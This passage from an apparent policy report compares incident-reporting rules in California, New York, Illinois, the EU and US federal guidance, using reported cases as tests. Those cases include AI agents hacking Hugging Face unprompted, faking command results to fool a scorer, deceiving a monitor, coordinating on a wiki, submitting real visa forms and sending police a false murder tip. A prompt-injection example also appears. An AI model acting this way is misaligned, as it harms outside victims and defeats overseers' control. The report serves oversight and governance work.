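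Having people read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would also help, but many incidents could still go undetected. If they read 10,000 and found nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, at 95% confidence. That would allow for some 140,000 incidents across the roughly 472 million transcripts that Anthropic's initial scan set aside. Outside searches offer another check. If Transluce found 20 cases and OpenAI had independently found 15 of them, that would suggest that OpenAI catches about three quarters of the cases that leave public traces. Both would have to publish comparable lists to make this estimate possible.

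They would also have to agree on which cases to count. OpenAI notifies an organisation when it sees a possible effect on its systems, and says this does not necessarily mean there was a security incident. Anthropic's October report includes a form that its instructions didn't forbid. Unless companies share a definition, one that reports more cases may just be using a broader definition.

### Minor incidents or a larger hidden problem?

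Anthropic says that the cases it published in October had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier breaches. OpenAI says that most of the activity it has reviewed was routine research. On this view, the number of reports makes the danger look greater than it is, since a careful search of hundreds of millions of transcripts will always find something odd. Some observers suspect that the companies enjoy the attention. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, called OpenAI's July statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", according to Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*.

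The suspicion is hard to reconcile with the cases that companies kept quiet. It is more plausible for a dramatic hack, which advertises a model's power, than for a false murder tip from a cheap model. Anthropic's October report also left out the names of most of the affected organisations, partly at their request, and the number of visa applications came from the State Department.

An AI expert interviewed by Reuters suspects that leading companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed, Mint reports. This is almost certainly true of lesser incidents, since OpenAI's review is unfinished and Anthropic plans to disclose new cases as it scans more transcripts. For breaches as serious as those of July, the evidence from Anthropic is more reassuring, because its wider search found no more. But in the most serious breach Anthropic found, the model's reasoning fooled a monitor,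 so the search could have missed a similar case.

Most of the known incidents may be minor, and many more may remain undiscovered. The limited harm so far is also weak evidence of how good the monitoring is. The visa applications failed because they were incomplete, and a spam filter stopped the murder tip. Anthropic accepts that the same behaviour could do much more damage in stronger models.

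## Incident reporting laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU

A developer that finds an unauthorised action in its logs may have to report it to a government, depending on where the developer operates and how much harm the action caused. The EU's AI Act has required such reports since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will require them from January 2027. OpenAI told the EU about the Hugging Face breach, but California officials said their law did not require a report.

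### The four sets of rules

AGORA's copy of California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same words to define the "critical safety incidents" that companies must report. In the EU, the AI Act sets out the duty in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice adds detail for the companies that sign it, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

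| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
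| What counts | Physical injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Same | Same | Death, or serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
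| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What becomes public | Anonymous yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymous yearly summary from 2028 | Anonymous yearly summary from 2029 | No automatic publication |
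| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's 15 days because New York's legislators bargained for it. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed 15 days, with a duty to report only once an incident had definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The change could matter in a case like the Hugging Face breach. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. If the attack had counted as a critical safety incident and both laws had been in force, New York would have required a report by 23 July and California by 4 August. New York's 72 hours might have started earlier, since OpenAI's staff knew by 27 June that agents were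 misusing an internal server.

The penalties differ much more. California can fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so its maximum fine is always less than 0.2% of the company's revenue, compared with 3% in the EU. Smaller frontier developers in California and New York have the same duty to report, but neither law sets a penalty if they don't. The Illinois penalties, listed in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), match New York's.

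All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Officials who know how to respond to a report can still use it, but other developers can't learn about the incident from it, and voters can't use it to judge whether the law is working. The yearly summaries may not reveal much either, because so few companies train models this large that a detailed description could identify the one involved.

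### The Hugging Face breach under the state definition

The state definition has four parts. The first covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, and the third covers loss of control of a model. Both apply only if someone dies or is injured, which didn't happen at Hugging Face.

The second part is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The attack partly fits, because the laws list cyber-attacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control, among the sources of catastrophic risk. But a risk is catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, and nobody has suggested that Hugging Face's losses came close to that.

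That leaves the fourth part, on deception, the only one that doesn't require harm. A report is due only if every element is present. The table applies each element to the breach and to the false tip about a murder that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police.

| Words in the definition | Hugging Face breach | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| "a frontier model" | Probably | Doubtful, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model |
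| "uses deceptive techniques" | Yes, in the transcripts with faked command results | Arguably, since it invented a witness |
| "against the frontier developer" | Arguably, since the agents wanted to fool what they thought was OpenAI's scorer | No, the tip went to the police |
| "to subvert the controls or monitoring" | Arguably, though OpenAI says its monitors' logs were unaffected | No |
| "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | Probably, since the test was meant to elicit hacking | Yes |
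| "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Disputed | No |

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) went through most of these elements in July and found the result unclear. At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's August report of falsified results in the transcripts strengthened the case for deception.

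SB 53's exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could exploit flaws in software, not whether they would deceive it. The exception therefore arguably doesn't apply, and Arnold and Llerena take the same view. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports instead that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

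The last element is the hardest. Hundreds of agents organised a cyber-attack that nobody had ordered, which is close to the conduct the law lists as a source of catastrophic risk. But the harm was limited, and Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in capability also increase the potential for harm. If any such increase were enough to meet this element, it would exclude very little.

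California's officials took the narrower view. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. METR and OpenAI published their reports 16 days later. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't address the evidence of deception. Snow's conclusion was reasonable given what the public knew in early August, though after METR's report the opposite conclusion would be reasonable too.

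The same argument would have arisen under the New York and Illinois laws, because they use the same definition. Their "reasonable belief" standard helps when a company is unsure what happened, but it doesn't define "materially increased". The developer is the first to judge what counts, and Arnold and Llerena object that this judgement often requires the information a report is supposed to provide.

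Even a compulsory report might have contained little detail. The states require the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and, in most cases, whether it involved internal use of the model. OpenAI could have met those requirements without mentioning that its on-call staff had let the test continue on 27 June.

At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the chair of the responsible committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the reporting thresholds when the law passed. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

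### The same breach under EU rules

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that led, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms in the first table. The definition doesn't mention deception or set a minimum number of victims. The Hugging Face breach doesn't clearly fit any of the listed harms, although unauthorised access to data might infringe data protection rights, and the damage to the company's systems might count as serious harm to property. The Code of Practice fits the breach better, because it gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, such as cyber-attacks involving a model.

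OpenAI had notified the European Commission by 23 July, three days after it linked its agents to the attack. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed this (EFE, *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the breach was reportable but future incidents may not be.

The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the duty to report applies only once a model is on the market. This is one reason it is unclear whether developers will have to report future incidents. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never released. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale in Europe, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*. OpenAI's duty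 to report was therefore fairly clear because of a small minority of the agents. If it had run the test on the research model alone, it could have argued that it did not have to report the attack to the EU.

This gap matters because developers run their newest models with the fewest safeguards before release. The state laws avoid it by defining a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not the developer has released it. The European think tank cep, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, asks the Commission to clarify how it treats incidents that occur before a model reaches the market.

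OpenAI's later conduct shows how uncertain the EU threshold is. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a noticeboard. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents on 4,584 pages. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report about this, but Regnier would not say when it arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay".

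OpenAI did not formally report another incident, which involved RubyGems, a software repository for the Ruby programming language. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Hijacking a wiki isn't obviously a serious harm to property or rights either, so OpenAI may have reported it partly because the story was already public or about to be. Published examples of reportable incidents would help companies more than another general definition.

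### The false police tip

The police tip is a much easier case. It doesn't meet the fourth part of the state laws' definition, which covers deception "against the frontier developer", because the model deceived the police and not Anthropic. A model that deceives the public is outside that part whatever its size. The tip also injured nobody, and Haiku 4.5 may be too small to count as a frontier model. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with smaller models but don't require it.

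The EU definition probably excludes the tip as well. A spam filter stopped the tip before investigators saw it, so it led to none of the listed harms. An arrest based on it would have seriously affected someone's rights, but the EU obligations that protect those rights would hardly apply to an arrest in Philadelphia.

Even if the tip had counted under these laws, Philadelphia's police could still have waited until 7 October to be told about it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, so it would have had to file a report by 1 October in New York or Illinois and by 13 October in California, but those reports would have gone to state agencies. None of the three laws requires a developer to tell the organisation its model has affected, though the developer must tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

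### Reports on internal use

Large developers in California must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could in principle reveal problems that no incident report covers, including models that evade oversight. Developers send them every three months unless they set another "reasonable schedule". In New York, developers need the regulator's agreement to use a different schedule.

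The phrase "any assessment" is the weak point in SB 53's reporting duty. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a duty depends on a company's own risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard, the company has an incentive to do fewer or less thorough assessments. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess risks from internal use. The summaries are confidential, so the public can't tell how well this works.

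The duty to follow a published framework may be more useful than the duty to report incidents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating the OpenAI breach, and only he can sue for the civil penalties in SB 53. He could ask whether OpenAI broke its own published rules or made misleading statements about them, even if the breach was not a critical safety incident.

### The EU's powers over large models

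The EU also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. This notice can be due while the model is still in training. New York and Illinois will require large developers to file a disclosure statement that gives the company's name, addresses, owners and contact people, but doesn't list its models.

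Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models. It can demand documents from a provider. If these aren't enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can require access to the model for these evaluations, including its source code, so unlike the British and American testing institutes, it doesn't depend on an agreement with the developer.

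The reported uses of these powers so far are mostly requests for information. By 1 September the Commission had sent formal requests to more than 30 AI providers, ABC Color reports. In October it demanded details from OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in their cybersecurity tests, according to Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating both companies, and notes that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. If a court ruled that the Act doesn't cover unreleased models, the AI Office would lose much of its power over models before release, which is when these incidents happened.

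The prospect of enforcement may already have had some effect. In June, Anthropic turned down a meeting about its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the Commission said it would secure access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began. By 23 July, Anthropic had let ENISA analyse the model but was still negotiating the terms of the Commission's tests.

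The AI Office has more than 140 staff, but only a little over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, but they would still struggle to review the answers of 30 companies while running demanding evaluations. The office will therefore probably need outside experts for some of the testing.

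### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to see unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

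Even with the requirement, the bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The auditor checks whether a company follows its framework and the law's other transparency rules, but the audit doesn't establish that a model is safe. If a company commits in its framework to stopping a test when agents misuse internal systems, an auditor could find that staff failed to do so. Without that commitment, the auditor may have nothing to report except a gap in the company's internal controls. The company can also redact the copy of the report it gives to the state, which makes it harder for officials to check the auditor's work.

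California passed two audit laws in 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law requires a company to use an auditor, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. The laws could still help Illinois's audit requirement work. That requirement will achieve little without enough qualified auditors, and developers subject to it could hire firms from California's register.

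### What GovAI wants to change

In September, GovAI made seven recommendations for improving incident reporting in the American states and the EU. Few have a close equivalent in current law.

| Recommendation | Nearest existing rule |
|---|---|
| Make reporting of near misses mandatory | Dangerous deception of the developer is reportable in the states before it causes harm |
| Include incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | State laws cover unreleased models; the EU's position is unclear |
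| Require independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses | Illinois's yearly audits |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | None in the state laws |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | States require unredacted copies of published documents for five years, but not logs |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | States keep reports confidential but don't protect companies from penalties |
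| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | EU reports must cover corrective measures |

The usual objection to reporting near misses is that agencies would get too many reports. The worry is fair, since an agency that receives thousands may miss the few that matter. *Trust but Verify* also treats how to sort incident reports as one of the main choices California still has to make, as Ziosi and her co-authors explain.

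Arnold and Llerena suggest that only the most severe events need a fast report. For the rest, companies could send periodic reports with combined, anonymous figures. Those reports would count the false police tip among the messages that agents sent to outsiders without permission. If the reports also gave the number of runs a company had searched, regulators could start to calculate the rates missing from today's disclosures.

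Another objection is that a report can become evidence against the company that files it. American companies have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, so the concern is mainly how they will act to avoid legal trouble. In Illinois the reports go directly to the attorney general, who can also sue the company. Prosecutors might treat what OpenAI's agents did as a crime if a person had done it. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law already gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting. Companies could also search their logs less thoroughly to avoid finding incidents they would have to report.

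A safe harbour would reduce that incentive, but it could also let a careless company escape the consequences by reporting quickly. A reasonable compromise would protect companies from fines for incidents they found and reported themselves, while leaving them liable to anyone they harmed and for hiding or destroying evidence. It would work best alongside rules on data preservation, because otherwise a company could report early and then delete the logs showing how much it knew.

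The case for independent investigations is the strongest of the seven, because OpenAI set the limits of the Hugging Face inquiry. GovAI notes that the EU rules don't require an outside investigation. The cep analysis recommends following aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified aircraft. They can investigate without the airline's invitation, and that power is the main thing METR lacked.

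### California's proposals of November 2026

SB 53 was a compromise that followed the veto of a stronger California bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 because he thought it might hold back innovation. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

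After the summer's incidents, Newsom asked state agencies to look again at several of the ideas he had rejected. The recommendations came out on 18 November, and Random Lengths News lists the main ones:

- The state would set minimum safety standards, and companies would need independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown.
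- The state could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

California most needs wider reporting, but SB 53 offers no easy way to add it. The law requires a yearly review of its definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not of a critical safety incident, although Newsom's office says the law was designed to keep up with evolving threats. New York's regulator has more freedom because the RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements, including more information after an incident.

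An emergency shutdown would depend on faster reports. The attack on Hugging Face lasted less than three days, so the state could have learned of it only after it ended, under either the 15-day or the 72-hour deadline. A shutdown order could still have helped prevent a later attack, such as the one on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. But the company would also need to be able to obey the order, and OpenAI's first attempt to shut down its research model in July missed a version. Verified containment plans are therefore as important as the power to order a shutdown. Neither a plan nor an order would stop copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

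The limit on self-improvement would be harder to apply. The state would have to measure how much of the work on a new model was done by AI, and Anthropic's estimate of that share relies on ratings by its models. A limit based on such figures would reward companies that measured less or counted in their own favour.

These recommendations would change state law, so they have no force until the legislature passes them. In September Newsom raised the possibility of a special session to address them.

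### The burden of several regimes

Developers may object that a wider California law would leave them with different rules in each state. Lawyers disagree about how serious this problem is. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as part of an emerging patchwork of state rules. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) emphasises that California, New York and Illinois all use the same basic template.

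For incident reports, the second view is currently more accurate. The three states use the same definition, and a company that reports within 72 hours meets every state's ordinary deadline. The extra work is sending a few more copies of a short document. Illinois's audits and the supervision fees in New York and Illinois are more substantial, but they don't duplicate anything in California. The objection would become stronger if California widened its definition and the others didn't, although a company could still meet all three laws by applying the broadest definition everywhere.

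California and New York can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least roughly equivalent to their own, which companies can then choose to follow instead. Illinois does the same but also requires independent audits. A company that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it breaks state law. California could therefore make even voluntary federal guidance binding on the companies that opted for it, provided the guidance was strict enough. The obvious candidate is the guidance on control incidents that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October.

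## The US federal guidance on control incidents

On 16 October 2026, NIST's CAISSI, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations whose AI agents may take actions nobody asked for. The document uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) throughout, following President Trump's order on terminology, but it is about today's AI agents.

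The agencies wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The Vanguard USA reports that CISA singled out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. OpenAI and AISI were testing agents with reduced safeguards when they lost control of them in July.

| Stage | Practices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff readiness | Give an agent only the access its task needs |
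| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and securing the monitors | Plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits |
| Respond | 5. Keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Shutting down undesired activity | Pause similar agents as well |
| Recover | 7. Checking containment before restarting | Replay the incident against the new controls |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Give affected organisations a timeline and transcripts |

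### What counts as a control incident

A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The definition covers only limits that the operator set to define the agent's task or to keep it under human oversight.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. The word "implicit" matters because operators can't list everything an agent shouldn't do. Claude Haiku 4.5's false murder tip, for example, broke none of the model's written instructions but was plainly outside its task. "Significant" is the vaguest part of the definition. The agencies say that severity may depend on what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems, but they set no minimum.

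An action can count as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company, so the definition is much broader than the one in the state laws, which mostly require injury or catastrophic harm. OpenAI's agents took administrator control of an internal server in late June, two weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. That would probably have counted as a control incident, and reporting it might have drawn attention to the problem in time.

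The NSA's own announcement describes control incidents less clearly than the guidance does. It calls them significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026). A company that relied on this description might leave out internal incidents, which can be the earliest warnings, so the definition in the guidance is the better one to follow.

The agencies also distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. A cybersecurity incident targets information or a computer system, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem. The Hugging Face breach was both, because AI agents broke into another company's systems without being instructed to. If a criminal steals an AI developer's customer records, that is only a cybersecurity incident. If an agent makes a payment or moves a machine without authorisation, that can be a control incident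 even if no computer's security has failed.

### Three test cases

Anthropic's visa application case seems to meet the definition. Nobody had told the model to submit the real form instead of the practice copy, and by doing so it left the exercise and used a live government service. Hoefer also thinks the case looks like a control incident. The main doubt is whether the applications were "significant", since they were incomplete and the State Department never processed them.

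The applications are harder to classify as cybersecurity incidents, because the model used a public form and the department said its systems were not compromised. But the federal definition also includes violations of law and of acceptable use policies, so the applications could arguably count as cybersecurity incidents too.

Suppose an agent researching flights reads a web page on which an attacker has hidden the instruction "send me the user's passwords", and the agent obeys. The guidance excludes this kind of attack, called a prompt injection, because the agent followed an instruction, although not one from its operator. The agencies also exclude backdoored models, which someone has built to misbehave when given a signal.

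The exclusion separates attacks on an agent from evidence of the agent's own propensity to exceed its limits. An injected instruction shows that an attacker can control the agent, and the remedy is better security against attackers. Counting these cases as control incidents would make it harder to see whether agents were becoming more or less likely to exceed their limits by themselves.

The distinction may be hard to apply while an incident is under way. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises this objection from an expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. Investigators can see which account an agent used, what it was allowed to do and what it did, but they often don't yet know why it did it. They can still stop the agent without knowing why, and classify the incident after reading the transcript.

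Instructions from other agents are a less clear case. In METR's sample of 100 agents that attacked Hugging Face, 25 were acting partly on an assignment from another agent. OpenAI's other agents were neither operators nor, in the usual sense, adversaries, so the attack should still count as uninstructed. The definition also refers to "one or more" agents, which suggests the agencies had group behaviour in mind.

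In the last case, an agent finds a way out of its test environment, but a filter blocks the connection just before it escapes. This is a near miss because it creates a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident without becoming one. The sensible reading is that an incident requires a limit to fail. If an attempt alone counted, on the grounds that it broke an implicit rule against escaping, there would be hardly any near misses. If the agent had switched off a monitor before the filter stopped it, a limit would have failed, and the event would have been an incident even though the agent never got out.

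### Detection, evidence and recovery

The agencies ask operators to define each agent's intended security boundaries and range of actions, because a monitor can't recognise an out-of-scope action unless the scope is defined. Monitoring should cover the model, the software that connects it to tools, the computer it runs on and the network. According to National Law Review, it should include the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. A problem that isn't visible in one layer may show up in another, as AISI's July incident did in network traffic.

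Both people and AI systems should test the monitors by trying to get past them. Operators should assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor reading it. They should also give agents no access to the monitoring software or its logs, which is a reasonable precaution because OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool on 19 July.

After an incident, the operator should preserve the evidence investigators need to reconstruct it, which may include the model's weights, the test environment and time-stamped logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Records of actions that the system rejected are also essential for investigating near misses, because a blocked attempt may leave no other trace. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check the analysis. METR could not do this fully in the Hugging Face investigation,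 where GPT-5.6 Sol analysed the behaviour of agents that included copies of itself.

Before restarting, the operator should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Senior leaders should also find the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face if it had followed this practice before resuming its cyber tests on 7 July, provided that staff had told leaders what they knew about the agents' message board.

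The agencies also warn that if an incident occurs during training, the company's fix should not reward the behaviour that caused it or make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

### Telling victims and the government

The guidance asks developers to notify organisations whose systems their agents compromised or exploited, including those that were only a route to the final target. It also asks developers to share timelines and transcripts with the people responding to the incident. No state law on frontier AI requires this.

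Notifying the wrong person about an incident is of little use. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for its handling of the case and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The guidance also recommends a way for outsiders to contact the developer, which would help when a victim notices the problem first.

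Under the guidance, developers should meet any legal duty to report and then voluntarily send CAISSI and the NSA information about control incidents and near misses. The agencies want these reports to explain why the agent acted as it did, which a list of compromised systems wouldn't do. Hoefer argues that collecting such reports would show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. It would also show which alarming behaviour in tests rarely leads to harm, and public reports of successful breaches can't show this.

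### Does voluntary guidance change anything?

Companies' past disclosures give some reason for doubt. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, has counted 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and 12% with the exact model and version. These incidents happened before the guidance, so they are a baseline for judging later disclosures rather than evidence that companies ignore it.

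National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, although the agencies say the document is not legal guidance. It also expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurers' questionnaires and lawsuits. That could put pressure on developers without any new law, but mostly after something has gone wrong and someone has sued. Fischer and Presta point out that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, which is hard to apply to an agent acting by itself. The benchmark would matter more in negligence claims, which don't require intent.

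The threat of lawsuits also discourages openness. National Law Review advises companies to have lawyers direct their investigations where appropriate, so that legal privilege may protect the findings. This advice is sensible for a company, but it could keep root-cause analysis from the people who most need it.

The October document is also a poor candidate for the federal standard that California would let companies follow in place of its own reporting rules. Its definition is broader than California's, but reporting to CAISSI and the NSA is voluntary. California would struggle to treat that as equivalent to its own requirement to report within 15 days.

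### The missing victims and the missing scale

A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance addresses the wrong people. By his count, four developers have disclosed about 30 cases, and roughly half affected outside organisations. None of those organisations was training or testing an agent at the time. He also notes that the guidance's list of layers to monitor omits accounts and access tokens, which agents use to get into other organisations' systems.

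His most useful recommendation is that companies keep logs for longer. His company would benefit from demand for such work, but the timing of OpenAI's disclosure of the Medicare breach supports the recommendation. Companies typically keep logs for 90 days, and OpenAI told Australia about the breach after 84. If it had waited another week, a victim with a 90-day policy would have begun to lose the evidence.

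It still makes sense to start with developers, because only they can contain an agent during training. In spring 2026 the United States and four allies published separate guidance for organisations adopting agents. It recommends introducing them gradually, with close monitoring and human oversight, according to *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026). But this doesn't help a police force or a wiki that never chose to use an agent. Their protection depends on ordinary security and on the developer alerting them quickly.

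The agencies have also left a common severity scale to future work. Until then, each company has to set its own criteria, so one may report a false police tip as a control incident while another dismisses it as insignificant. Waiting may make sense, since a scale based on a few dozen known incidents might fit later ones badly. But the agencies could publish worked examples now, starting with the visa applications, and revise them as reports come in.

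### NIST's further plans

NIST is also revising SP 800-61, its general incident response guidance. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. This would extend the distinction between target and source to ordinary AI systems as well as those of frontier developers. NIST also plans to examine what AI systems should log and to set up a group where organisations can share lessons. It has set no deadlines.

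The plans follow a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports their concerns that disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that can use many connected services, and that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because a model can behave differently each time. Participants also saw a conflict between keeping prompts and outputs as evidence and protecting the private information in them. Keeping logs for longer would worsen that conflict.

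### The Super Intelligence Force's reporting process

The White House has taken a firmer line than the three agencies. President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Its tasks include reviewing how agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Force called reporting incidents and repairing the harm a national security duty and said it would not tolerate delays. But RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* notes that the Force's statement named no penalties.

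At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the Force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a notification process. The process is meant to cover more than control incidents, so the case of the agent that obeyed a hidden instruction on a web page could be reportable to the Force even though the October guidance excludes it.

Clayton said on 17 October that the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He also rejected the idea that an agent's autonomy excuses its developer. The Force has until 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation, to make recommendations.

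The new process does not appear to have been working by December 2026. On 30 November Fischer and Presta wrote that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, and that no federal law clearly required them to report such incidents.

A mandatory process could take much longer than the Force's deadline suggests. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the rule that would put it into effect was still under White House review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

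Even when that rule takes effect, it will mainly produce reports from organisations that have been attacked, which can't report an agent that took over a server inside its developer's own network. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, but other developers would need a separate rule. If Michael bases one on the October definition, he will first have to define "significant", because it would be unfair to fine a company under a threshold that nobody has set.

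## The US advisory on distillation by Chinese companies

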